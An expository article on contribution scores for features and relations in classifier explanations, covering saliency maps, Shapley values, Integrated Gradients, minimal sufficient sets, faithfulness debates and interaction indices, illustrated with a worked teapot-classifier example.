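# Contribution scores for features and relations in explanations of a classifier, and whether they are faithful to the model

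## What contribution scores for features and relations are

A contribution score is a signed number that represents how much one part of an input (a feature), or one relation between features, raised or lowered a classifier's output for a class. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into teapots and vases or molecules into toxic and harmless. Most modern classifiers return a class and some measure of confidence without giving reasons, so people compute contribution scores afterwards to recover part of the reasons. Most methods score only individual features, while a smaller number also score relations between them.

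Suppose a neural network classifies a photograph as a teapot. The spout is on the right of the picture and the handle is on the left. One explanation is a saliency map, a copy of the picture in which the pixels that most affect the output are brightest, in this case those of the spout and the handle. Another is a list of parts with scores, such as +3 for the spout, +2 for the handle and −1 for some painted flowers. A third gives a score, such as +1.5, to the statement that the spout is right of the handle. These numbers are illustrative. The example comes from *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, in which Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) trained a network to tell teapots from vases and explained its decisions through parts and their positions.

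The map shows where the network is sensitive, but the reader has to guess whether colour, texture or shape matters there. The list names the parts and gives each a direction. Both are consistent with two different classifiers. One adds up evidence for spouts and handles wherever they occur, while the other also responds to where the spout lies relative to the handle. If somebody moves the spout in the image to the far side of the handle, only the second classifier changes its output. A score for the arrangement of the parts is a claim about which of these classifiers one has.

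Some classes differ only in how their parts are arranged. Finzel and colleagues also used pictures of faces in which the eyes, nose and mouth are either in their natural places or randomly swapped, so both classes contain the same parts. Their method, CoReX, gives the parts signs and states the arrangement as a logical rule, which has no number of its own. They also point out that the teapot rule holds only for teapots that face right, so it describes a subgroup and not teapots in general.

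### Class score, feature, concept, sign and size

Before a network reports probabilities, it computes one unbounded number for each class, the class score (also "logit"). The softmax then turns the class scores into probabilities that sum to one. A feature's contribution can depend on which of these quantities is being explained. Suppose a network gives the photograph class scores of 4 for teapot and 2 for vase, which makes the probability of teapot 0.88. Covering the flowers lowers the vase score to 0 and leaves the teapot score unchanged, so the probability of teapot rises to 0.98. The flowers therefore lowered the probability of teapot without affecting its class score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred class scores because a class can become more probable merely because the scores of other classes fall. A survey by Sarpong and Commey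 (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also takes the class score as the quantity to explain.

A feature is any part of the input that receives a score, such as a group of pixels, a word, a table column, or an atom in a molecule. A concept is a feature that a person can name and that recurs across images, such as a wheel or a spout. People usually name a concept after it has been identified. In CoReX, each filter (a unit that responds to one learned visual pattern) in the network's final convolutional layer counts as a concept, and a person labels it by looking at the images in which it contributed most.

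The sign of a contribution score gives the direction of a feature's effect and the size gives its strength, but what the sign means depends on a convention. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) gives two definitions with opposite sign conventions. In the definition for many classes, a positive entry means that raising the feature makes the predicted class less likely, while in the definition for two classes, it means that raising the feature makes the positive class more likely. The effect of raising a feature also differs from the effect of having it. For petal length, the sign can show how the prediction changes if the petal grows a little, but for a spout it is more natural to ask what happens if the spout is removed.

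Whatever the convention, the score describes only the classifier. If a hospital's model gives blood pressure a large positive score for heart disease, that doesn't show how lowering the patient's blood pressure would affect the heart. Sarpong and Commey call confusing the model's behavior with real-world effects a major source of misinterpretation.

### How a saliency map and a Shapley value come about

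A saliency map is based on how fast the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. A single backward pass through the network, the same computation used in training, gives this rate for all pixels at once. Simonyan and colleagues then discard the sign of each rate and keep the largest magnitude among the three colour channels. Their maps therefore mark pixels where a small change has a large effect, but do not show whether a bright patch is evidence for or against the class. Some later heatmaps, including those in CoReX, keep the sign.

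Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in game theory in 1953. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) describes it as a way to distribute the contributions to a cooperative game fairly. For a classifier, the players are the features. They are added one at a time, starting from none, and the change in the classifier's output is recorded at each step. This is repeated for every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when that feature is added.

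Suppose, ignoring the flowers, that the teapot score is 0 with neither part, 2 with the spout alone, 1 with the handle alone and 5 with both. If the spout comes first, it adds 2 and the handle then adds 3. If the handle comes first, it adds 1 and the spout then adds 4. The averages are 3 for the spout and 2 for the handle, which sum to the score of 5 with both parts. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) list this kind of sum among the properties they want from any such score. Ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so in practice programs sample the orders or use shortcuts.

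The list doesn't show how much of the value comes from combining the parts. Separately the parts are worth 2 and 1, but together they are worth 5. The extra 2 comes from combining them, and the Shapley value gives half of it to each part.

### Three kinds of relation

When a paper scores a "relation", the word may refer to that extra 2. In other papers it refers to a position in space or a link in a graph, and a reader who confuses these meanings will test the wrong thing.

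The arrangement of two features is a relation that can change while both features stay present. *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks* (Ge, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) tests this with a photograph of a fire engine, moving the wheels from the bottom of the vehicle into the sky and keeping every part in the picture. The scores for the relations between the wheels and the neighbouring parts went down, as they should if they track position. However, the demonstration covers only two images, and the scores come from a second network trained to imitate the classifier, so the drop is primarily evidence about that second network.

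A joint effect, or interaction, is the part of the output that features produce together and none produces alone. In *Towards Symbolic XAI*, Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024) use the sentence "That was not bad", which a sentiment classifier rates as positive. A method that scores single words gave high scores to both "not" and "bad". But each word scored low in the absence of the other, and the combination of the two scored high. From the first set of scores, a reader might well have concluded that "bad" is a positive word.

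An edge is a link that is itself part of the input, as when the classifier receives a graph. Examples are chemical bonds between atoms and friendships in a social network. In *GNNExplainer*, Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) describe a natural check, which is to delete the edge, leave both of its ends in place, and see whether the probability of the prediction drops sharply. Their own method gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1. This weight measures importance but has no sign, so strictly speaking, it is not a contribution score.

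These kinds can overlap in one input. Ying and colleagues mention tasks in which an edge matters only if another path closes a cycle with it, which is a joint effect of edges. In the teapot arithmetic, the extra 2 might depend on the spout being right of the handle, or it might appear whenever both parts are in the picture, regardless of position. We can find out which by moving a part, but not by removing parts. Notation does little to distinguish the kinds because, as Schnake and colleagues observe, the same type of pairwise score has been used for the relevance of an edge, a joint contribution, and the similarity of two pixels. They also note that some methods score ordered pairs and others unordered ones. Order matters for "spout right of handle" but not for a joint effect.

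### From gradients to scored relations

Before 2009, the usual tools ranked features for a whole data set. Baehrens and colleagues wanted to explain individual predictions, which they wrote only decision trees could then do. They proposed using the local gradient of the class probability, which gives one signed number per feature. In the classic iris data set, for example, *Iris setosa* is distinguished from *Iris versicolor* by its smaller petals, and *Iris virginica* by its larger ones, but a single ranking would show only that petals matter. For classifiers that give no probabilities, Baehrens and colleagues trained a second classifier to mimic the first and took the gradients from the mimic, so explanation by surrogate model is as old as explanation by gradient in this line of work.

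In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues applied the earlier paper's gradient idea to a deep network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered parts of an image and observed how the classifier's output changed, an early case of scoring by removal. Several methods followed, including LIME, which fits a small linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of one input. Lundberg and Lee then showed that six existing methods, including LIME, share one form, a sum of the separate effects of single features, with no term for relations.

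Ge and colleagues trace the use of concepts in explanations from TCAV, which measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept the user supplies, to ACE, which finds the concepts automatically. Their system, VRX, added signed scores for the spatial relations between concepts. CoReX's logical rules and Schnake and colleagues' scores for word combinations both date from 2024. *OCCAM* (2026) stores each concept's score for an image with the edited image used to compute it, so that the evidence stays available for later queries.

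Feature scores have been studied the longest, but different methods still give conflicting results. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six feature-scoring methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every method makes assumptions. The comparison did not include scores for relations.

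### Faithful, plausible, and in agreement

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, illustrate the difference with an invented system that highlights words in a text. The system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when the classifier is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights are unrelated to how the classifier reached its output. So neither users' approval nor their success at a task can establish that an explanation is faithful. A person would pick out the spout and the handle on a teapot, so the scores for those parts are plausible before anyone has tested them.

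In a narrower sense that can be checked, a single score is faithful if it matches the effect of its feature or relation on the classifier itself. Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation simplifies the model and so must fail on some inputs, and they ask for measures of how faithful a method is on particular tasks and inputs. They also point out that highlighting parts of an input assumes the parts contribute independently. The best reason for scoring relations is that this assumption fails for phrases like "not bad", where the effect of one word depends on the other.

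Agreement is the share of inputs on which a surrogate model and the classifier give the same class. Papers often call it fidelity, which is easily confused with faithfulness. Two models can agree for different reasons. If every teapot in a collection has both a spout and a lid, a model that checks for spouts and one that checks for lids will agree on all of them. Finzel and colleagues report agreement of 0.997 between their rules and the network on 331 images of teapots and vases, or one mismatch. They then switched off the network's filters for the concepts in the rules, in addition to filters they had already set aside as irrelevant. The network still classified every image correctly. Removing the concepts also removed their arrangement, so the network needed neither to get the classes right, though its class scores may have changed without changing a class. On the faces with swapped parts,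 agreement was slightly lower, at 0.986, and the same step reduced the network's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) from 0.99 to 0.30. The face rules involved 44 concepts and the teapot rules only 10, so the step removed more concepts for the faces. Even so, one could not have predicted from the agreement figures that the effects would differ so much.

The remaining question for any score is this: if the score is right, what should happen when the feature or relation changes? For a positive score, we expect the following:

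| What has the score | The change | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Feature: the spout | Cover the spout | The teapot score falls |
| Arrangement: spout right of handle | Move the spout to the other side and keep both parts | The teapot score falls |
| Joint effect: "not" with "bad" | Remove each word in turn, then both | The two words together add more than the sum of what each adds alone |
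| Edge: a bond between two atoms | Delete the bond and keep both atoms | The class score falls |

A negative score means the classifier's output should change in the opposite direction, and a score near zero means it should change little. A score that comes from a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so it may not predict what happens when a whole spout is covered. Covering the spout also requires choosing a baseline, the value that stands for absence. The baseline could be a grey patch, a blur or a piece of plain background, and each can give the same spout a different score.

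## Choosing what a score measures: removal, gradient or Shapley value

Removing a feature, changing it slightly, and averaging its effect over all orders are three ways to turn a classifier's behaviour into a contribution score. They can give the same feature three different numbers, sometimes with different signs. A small invented classifier shows where the differences come from. Let s be 1 if a picture contains a spout and 0 if it doesn't, let h be 1 if it contains a handle, and let r be 1 if the spout is right of the handle. The teapot score is

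f = 2s − h + 4shr

A spout adds 2 points. A handle by itself subtracts 1 point, perhaps because many vases in the training pictures had handles. The last term adds 4 points only if the picture has both parts and the spout is on the right. A picture that meets all three conditions scores 2 − 1 + 4 = 5. The baseline is 0 for each variable, which means the part is missing or the spout isn't on the right.

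### Three formulas for one picture

The removal score is the output for the actual picture minus the output once a single feature has gone to its baseline:

removal(i) = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline)

Without the spout, the score drops from 5 to −1, so the spout gets 6. Without the handle, it drops to 2, so the handle gets 3. If both parts stay but the spout moves to the other side, it drops to 1, so the relation gets 4. These contributions add up to 13, although the picture scores only 5, because each of the three changes loses the 4-point bonus and the sum counts it three times.

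The gradient score is the rate at which the output changes as one variable changes and the others stay fixed:

gradient(i) = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient is 2 + 4hr = 6 for the spout, −1 + 4sr = 3 for the handle, and 4sh = 4 for the relation. These values match the removal scores because f is linear in each variable when the other two stay fixed. Deep networks are rarely linear over the whole range from "present" to "absent".

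Written as a formula, the Shapley value's average over all orders is

Shapley(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't contain i, and n is the number of features. The value v(S) is the output when the features in S are present and the rest are at their baselines. The first bracket is the share of the n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, there are six orders. The handle raises the score by 3 points in the two orders where it comes last and lowers the score by 1 point in the other four, so its Shapley value is (3 + 3 − 1 − 1 − 1 − 1)/6 = 0.33. The Shapley value is 3.33 for the spout and 1.33 for the relation. The three values add up to 5, the full score.

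The handle is therefore worth 3, 0.33 or −1, and all three scores are correct. Someone who wants to know what happens if the handle is out of frame needs the 3, and someone who has to divide the 5 points among their causes can use the 0.33. The −1 is the handle's effect on an otherwise empty picture. A reader who sees only "handle: +0.33" can't work out the other two scores.

### Why one relation is worth 4 or 1.33

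The relation's removal score is 4 because the picture loses 4 points when the spout moves to the other side. The Shapley value splits those 4 points equally among the three things the bonus requires, so the relation gets 1.33. The smaller number doesn't mean the relation matters less.

The Shapley value has a further difficulty with relations, because computing it requires v for every set of features (a coalition, in game theory), including sets that contain a relation but not its parts. A picture can't show a spout to the right of a handle without showing both. Three of the eight combinations of s, h and r are therefore impossible, but the formula for f still returns a number for them.

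Those numbers affect the result. A second formula, g = 2s − h + 4r, gives the same score as f for each of the five pictures that can exist, so no experiment with pictures could tell the two apart. Their Shapley values differ only because the formulas give different scores to pictures that nobody can make. The values for g are 2 for the spout, −1 for the handle and 4 for the relation, compared with 3.33, 0.33 and 1.33 for f.

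One remedy is to average only over the two orders in which both parts arrive before the relation. Both formulas then give 2, −1 and 4, which still add up to 5. Removal needs a similar rule that also sets r to 0 whenever the spout or the handle is removed. Both formulas then give 6, 3 and 4. Edges in a graph depend on their ends in the same way. For example, a chemical bond can't be present without its two atoms. A joint effect doesn't raise this problem, because it isn't a separate thing to add or remove.

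### Choosing the baseline

Suppose the spout is on the right in half of all comparable pictures. Instead of setting r to 0, one could average the classifier's output over both positions. The relation's removal score is then 5 − (5 + 1)/2 = 2, half of what it was. Setting r to 0 compares the picture with one in which the spout is on the wrong side, while averaging compares it with one in which the side is unknown.

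Popular methods differ on exactly this choice. As Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) explain in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, SHAP (Lundberg and Lee's tool for estimating Shapley values) takes its baseline from the training data, while Integrated Gradients usually takes a single input, such as an all-black image. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline b to the input x and multiplies it by the distance travelled:

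IG(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

For the teapot with baseline 0, the spout's gradient at a fraction α of the way along the line from the baseline to the teapot is 2 + 4α², which averages 3.33. The handle gets 0.33 and the relation 1.33, the same as their Shapley values. However, the line passes through pictures with half a spout that is half to the right.

If each variable is instead 0 or 1 with equal chance, independently of the others, the average score is 1. The Shapley values divide the remaining 4 points into 2.17 for the spout, 0.67 for the handle and 1.17 for the relation. The handle's score has doubled, although the classifier and the picture are the same.

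### Score, probability or decision

Many tools explain a probability instead of the class score. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns a score of 5 into a probability of 0.993. Removing the spout lowers the score to −1 and the probability to 0.27, so the spout's removal score is 0.72. But the logistic curve is almost flat at 5, with a slope of 0.0066, so the spout's gradient is only 6 × 0.0066, or about 0.04. This is called saturation, because the probability is so close to 1 that small changes in the score barely affect it. A saliency map made from this probability would be faint over the spout, although covering the spout changes the class.

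The change of quantity can also reverse a sign. For the probability, the Shapley values are 0.51 for the spout, −0.10 for the handle and 0.09 for the relation, whereas the handle's value was mildly positive before. When the handle is added last, it still contributes 3 points, but near the top of the curve they raise the probability by only 0.11. When it is added first, it subtracts 1 point, which lowers the probability by 0.23 because the curve is steeper near the middle. The sign of the handle's Shapley value is therefore ambiguous unless a report names the quantity being explained.

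A third option is to explain only the decision, for example "teapot if f is above 0". *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) looks for the smallest sets of features that settle a yes-or-no decision whatever values the other features take. The paper calls such a set a prime-implicant explanation, later papers call it an abductive explanation, and we will call it a minimal sufficient set. With the spout present, f is 1, 2 or 5 depending on the handle and the relation, so it is always above 0. Without the spout, f is never above 0. The spout alone is therefore the only minimal sufficient set.

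Formal feature attribution, which *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) proposed, turns these sets into scores. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026) use it in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* and write it as a simple proportion:

FFA(i) = (number of minimal sufficient sets that contain i) / (number of minimal sufficient sets)

The spout gets 1, and the handle and the relation get 0. The relation supplies 4 of the 5 points but gets 0 because it doesn't affect whether the score exceeds 0. If the threshold were 3, the classifier would need all three conditions, and each would get 1. These scores run from 0 to 1 and have no sign, so they measure involvement in a decision and aren't contribution scores in the strict sense.

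Counting how many sets contain a feature can also hide differences between features. Shih and colleagues describe a classifier that admits students based on work experience, grades, an entrance exam and whether they are first-time applicants. Their table of decisions implies that a student with all four has three minimal sufficient sets: experience and grades; experience, a first application and the exam; and grades, a first application and the exam. Each feature occurs in two of the three sets, so all four score 0.67. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* also offers a weighted version. If one unit of credit per set is split equally among its members, experience and grades each get an average of 0.28 per set, and the other two features get 0.22. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) also maps the collection of minimal sufficient sets to one importance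 score per feature.

Sufficiency also has a baseline problem, because it depends on which changes to the input are allowed. Cuartas Granada and colleagues explain why a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a word letter by letter, accepts or rejects it. Their machine rejects the word "ceccd". If each of the other letters may change only into another single letter, the "e" in second place guarantees rejection. If the other letters may change into strings of any length, the "e" no longer suffices, but "e" followed directly by "c" does, so the explanation now includes how two letters are arranged.

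### What a gradient score can guarantee

Many different scores can be correct, so it would help to have a definition of faithfulness that picks out one. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) gives two definitions for features that vary continuously, such as income or blood pressure.

A method is qualitatively faithful if raising a feature with a positive score always raises the probability of the class and lowering it always lowers the probability, with the reverse for a negative score. The method is locally faithful if this holds for sufficiently small changes around each input, and globally faithful if it holds for changes of any size. A stronger version also requires that the classifier ignore any feature with a score of 0.

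Global faithfulness often can't be achieved. Potyka and colleagues give the example of an anomaly detector whose output is the logistic function of x², so the output is high whenever x is far from 0 in either direction. The output falls from 0.56 to 0.50 as x rises from −0.5 to 0, then climbs to 0.73 as x rises to 1. A score for x has only one sign, so it can't describe both the fall and the rise. Potyka and colleagues expect similar behaviour in health models, where both low and high blood pressure may indicate a problem.

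For differentiable classifiers, which have a gradient at every input, they prove that the gradient is always locally qualitatively faithful. If the classifier is also monotonic, so that each feature pushes the output in only one direction, the gradient's signs hold globally. No locally faithful method can give a feature a positive score where the gradient is negative, or vice versa.

Quantitative faithfulness concerns size. If C is the probability of the class and the input x changes by a small amount d, the scores should predict the new output:

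C(x + d) = C(x) + Σ dᵢ · score(i) + error

The approximation error has to shrink faster than d as d goes to 0. Potyka and colleagues prove that only the gradient meets this condition. Any other set of scores is a worse approximation for sufficiently small changes.

The proof is hard to dispute, but it depends mostly on accepting a definition of quantitative faithfulness that is nearly the definition of a derivative. Potyka and colleagues acknowledge that one could formalise the idea in other ways. Their definition also concerns only small changes. If we let the teapot's variables vary continuously, the gradient of 0.04 for the spout is quantitatively faithful to the probability but useless for predicting the drop of 0.72 when the spout disappears. A spout that is either present or absent doesn't satisfy the conditions, and neither does the relation "right of", although the horizontal distance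 between the spout and the handle would.

Potyka and colleagues also tested methods on logistic regression, where each feature has a known weight. On three data sets (banknotes, breast cancer and diabetes), they computed the rank correlation between the weights and each method's scores. The correlation was 1.00 on all three for the gradient and between 0.98 and 1.00 for LIME. For SHAP it was only −0.07, 0.17 and 0.27, and they conclude from this that SHAP doesn't capture the classifier's true behaviour.

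That conclusion is too strong. For a linear score, the Shapley value of a feature is its weight times the feature's value minus its average. A feature with a large weight and an average value should therefore get a score near 0. In the diabetes data, body mass index has a weight of 2.86, but its SHAP score for the first test patient is −0.006, as expected if her index is slightly below average. The weight measures how sensitive the model is to a feature, whereas the Shapley value also depends on how far the patient's value is from the average. The low correlations mainly show that the two scores aren't interchangeable.

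The theory and the experiments concern single features. Potyka and colleagues suggest using second derivatives to measure the joint effects of pairs. Researchers have since applied removal, gradient and Shapley scores to argument graphs, where each satisfies a different set of formal principles.

### The case against Shapley scores

The most persistent critics of Shapley scores work on minimal sufficient sets. They call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise. They argue that irrelevant features should score 0 and relevant ones should not. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) found small classifiers whose Shapley scores break both rules. They define v(S) as the classifier's average output over all inputs that match the explained input on the features in S, weighted equally.

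The clearest example appears in a later overview by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. A model has two features, each either 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1, whatever the second is. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when the second is 1. For the input (1, 1), the first feature alone determines the output, so the second is irrelevant. Yet the Shapley value of the first feature is 0 and that of the second is 0.25.

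The average output over all four inputs is 0.75. Fixing the first feature at 1 raises the average to 1, a gain of 0.25. But if the second feature is already fixed at 1, the average is 1.25, and fixing the first lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The gain and loss cancel, so the first feature's average contribution is 0. The second feature adds 0.5 if it is fixed first and nothing if it is fixed second, so its average contribution is 0.25.

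*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that yes-or-no functions with irrelevant features ranked above relevant ones exist for any number of variables, so the problem isn't limited to small examples. Létoffé and colleagues find the same problem in models with continuous inputs and outputs, including one without jumps or unlimited slopes. These results show that the problem can occur in many kinds of model, but not how often it occurs in trained networks.

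A second objection is that the scores are right and people commonly misread them. When the first feature is unknown, learning that the second is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25, and the Shapley value takes this change into account. The usual axioms require a score of 0 for a feature that never changes v, but they also allow that score for a feature with large effects that cancel. The critics can accept most of this and still have a point, because people do read a score of 0 as "this played no part". That reading is false in the two-feature model, even though the scores there explain the output itself and no threshold is involved.

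Létoffé and colleagues attribute the problem to v, so they keep the Shapley formula and set v(S) to 1 if the features in S suffice for the decision and to 0 if they don't. For the teapot and the decision "f above 0", the spout scores 1 and the other two score 0. For "f above 3", each scores one third. With this v, a feature scores 0 if and only if it is irrelevant. No fast method is known for computing these scores exactly, so their tool, nuSHAP, estimates them by sampling orders of the features. For complex models, it also tests sufficiency on only a sample of inputs, and counts a set as sufficient if the sample contains no counterexample.

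Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features according to nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven data sets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 for iris flowers and 0.70 for another small data set, but 0.05 for one of the larger tables and 0.00 for images of handwritten digits. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which fits the larger data sets better than the smaller ones. The comparison can't show which ranking is right unless one already accepts that scores should measure sufficiency.

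Apart from the choice of definition, estimating Shapley values can introduce error. Huang and Marques-Silva compared SHAP's output with exact Shapley values on 3,200 inputs from six data sets, using classifiers simple enough to compute both. SHAP ranked all the features in the same order as the exact values for only 113 of the inputs, or 3.5%. How a particular program approximates Shapley values therefore matters even to a reader who accepts the definition.

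Defenders of SHAP quoted by Létoffé and colleagues point to published discoveries in science and engineering that used it. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity doesn't establish rigour, and they want the main conclusions of studies that relied on SHAP to be reassessed. The dispute concerns only feature scores, and none of these papers scores an arrangement or an edge.

### The impossibility theorems

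Bilodeau and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without using minimal sufficient sets. They consider any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores for an input add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, but the plain gradient isn't complete.

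Someone might use such a contribution score to choose between two hypotheses about the model near an input, for instance that raising an applicant's credit score raises the chance of a loan, or that it lowers it. By the theorem, no rule for reading the contribution score can guarantee better results than guessing. The guaranteed rates of correct answers under the two hypotheses add up to at most 1, and flipping a coin also gives a total of 1.

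The reason is visible with a single feature, where completeness requires the contribution score to equal the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline. If the model gives the applicant 0.6 and the baseline applicants 0.4 on average, the contribution score is +0.2. Whether a slightly higher credit score would raise or lower the output depends on the model's slope at the applicant, which can't be determined from these two numbers. We can also produce any contribution score by changing the model's outputs for people far from the applicant while leaving the model unchanged nearby. Linearity extends this construction to models with more features.

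The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the input and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks are. The theorem doesn't cover linear models, which most methods describe correctly. It also doesn't apply to the gradient, provided the changes are small enough, because the gradient doesn't use a baseline. This agrees with what Potyka and colleagues proved in a different way.

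The theorem considers the worst model in a huge class, and training might produce models on which the methods work better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and tested whether each method could find the direction in which to change a feature and whether it could detect if the output is sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tabular data sets. On images, every method performed close to guessing, but these tests treated each pixel as a feature, so they are weak evidence about scores for parts such as spouts.

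Another reply is that completeness was never meant for predicting local changes. That is a fair description of the formula, but researchers have used Shapley values to draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' hazard ratio. The theorem shows that this inference is unsafe.

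The theorem doesn't strictly cover features that are either present or absent, such as the spout, but the same gap appears in the teapot example. The formula (10s + h + 4r)/3 has the same Shapley values as f, yet removing the handle lowers the formula's score by 0.33 points and f's by 3. We can't distinguish the two by their Shapley values, but we can by running the model on one picture without a handle. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a suitably smooth model responds to small changes in ten pixels. Testing an arrangement of two parts may take only a few edited pictures, as long as the edit changes nothing else.

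### What sets relation scores apart

The formulas for removal, gradient and Shapley value apply to anything one can switch off or vary, so papers that score an arrangement or an edge often use one of these three. Their scores usually differ from an ordinary saliency map or list of Shapley values in the unit scored and the model they are computed on.

A graph classifier takes edges as input, so one can score an edge on the classifier itself. A photo classifier takes only pixels, so the relation r is not one of its inputs. One can instead move the spout in the picture and run the same classifier again, which gives a removal score for the arrangement. One can also apply the formula to a second model that takes parts and their relations as inputs, as Ge and colleagues do. Even an exact score is then exact only for the second model.

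Joint effects are the main exception because they need a different formula, an interaction index, which combines the outputs for several sets of features. The table shows the results for the single units of the teapot picture.

| Score | Question it answers | Spout | Handle | Spout right of handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect alone, on f | What does this add to an empty picture? | 2 | −1 | No such picture |
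| Removal, on f | How far does the score fall if only this goes? | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Gradient, on f | How fast does the score change if this changes slightly? | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Shapley value, on f | What is this one's share of the 5 points, averaged over all orders? | 3.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Removal, on the probability | How far does the probability fall if only this goes? | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Gradient, on the probability | How fast does the probability change if this changes slightly? | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
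| Shapley value, on the probability | What is this one's share of the rise from 0.50 to 0.99? | 0.51 | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| Formal feature attribution, for "f above 0" | What share of the minimal sufficient sets contains this? | 1 | 0 | 0 |

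## Scoring the joint effect of several features

An interaction index compares what two features do together with what each does alone. The simplest version needs four outputs of the classifier:

joint effect = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

The last term is needed because each of the two subtracted outputs already includes the baseline output. The result is 0 if the features' separate effects simply add up, positive if together the features raise the output by more than that sum, and negative if they raise it by less. It can be negative because the two features work against each other or because they are redundant, as when a review contains both "awful" and "terrible" and either word would have been enough.

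The choice between class score and probability matters even more here than for single features. Suppose each of two words adds 3 points to a class score that starts at 0, and together they add 6. The joint effect on the class score is 0, but on the probability it is 0.998 − 0.953 − 0.953 + 0.500 = −0.41, because the logistic curve flattens near the top. A reader could easily mistake this for an interaction the network learned between the two words, so computing joint effects on class scores is safer.

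### From four outputs to the Shapley interaction index

With more than two features, the four outputs also depend on which other features are present. Suppose a sentiment classifier is given parts of the sentence "not very good". Without "very", it outputs −2 for "not good", −1 for "not", 2 for "good" and 0 for an empty sentence, so the joint effect of "not" and "good" is −2 − (−1) − 2 + 0 = −3. With "very", it outputs −2 for the full sentence, −1 for "not very", 3 for "very good" and 0 for "very", so the joint effect is −2 − (−1) − 3 + 0 = −4.

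The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens proposed in game theory, averages over all such contexts. For features i and j and a set S of other features, the four-output difference is

Δ(S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

and the index is

I(i, j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · Δ(S)

The sum runs over every set S that contains neither i nor j. The weights are the same as for the Shapley value, except that i and j are treated as a single feature. For "not" and "good" there are two such sets, the empty set and {"very"}, each with a weight of one half, so the index is −3.5.

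With n features, scoring one pair requires 2ⁿ⁻² differences, which is 256 for 10 features and 262,144 for 20. The pairs share outputs, so scoring all of them takes 2ⁿ runs of the classifier, which is 1,024 for 10 features and more than a million for a sentence of 20 words. No efficient exact method is known for classifiers in general, so programs sample the sets of features.

### Integrated Hessians

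Derivatives can score a joint effect without listing subsets of features. The second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ measures how fast the gradient for one feature changes as the other feature changes, so it is 0 everywhere if the effects of the two features simply add. Like the gradient, though, it can be close to 0 at an input where the output is saturated, which is a weakness in a score.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, solve this by applying Integrated Gradients twice. The first application gives feature i a score. That score is itself a function of the input, so one can ask how much feature j contributed to it, and a second application gives the answer. For two different features, the result is

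Γ(i, j) = (xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f(b + αβ(x − b))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

where b is the baseline. The method is called Integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. Each feature also has a term with itself, Γ(i, i), which is its Integrated Gradients score minus its joint effects with all other features. All the terms together add up to f(x) − f(b).

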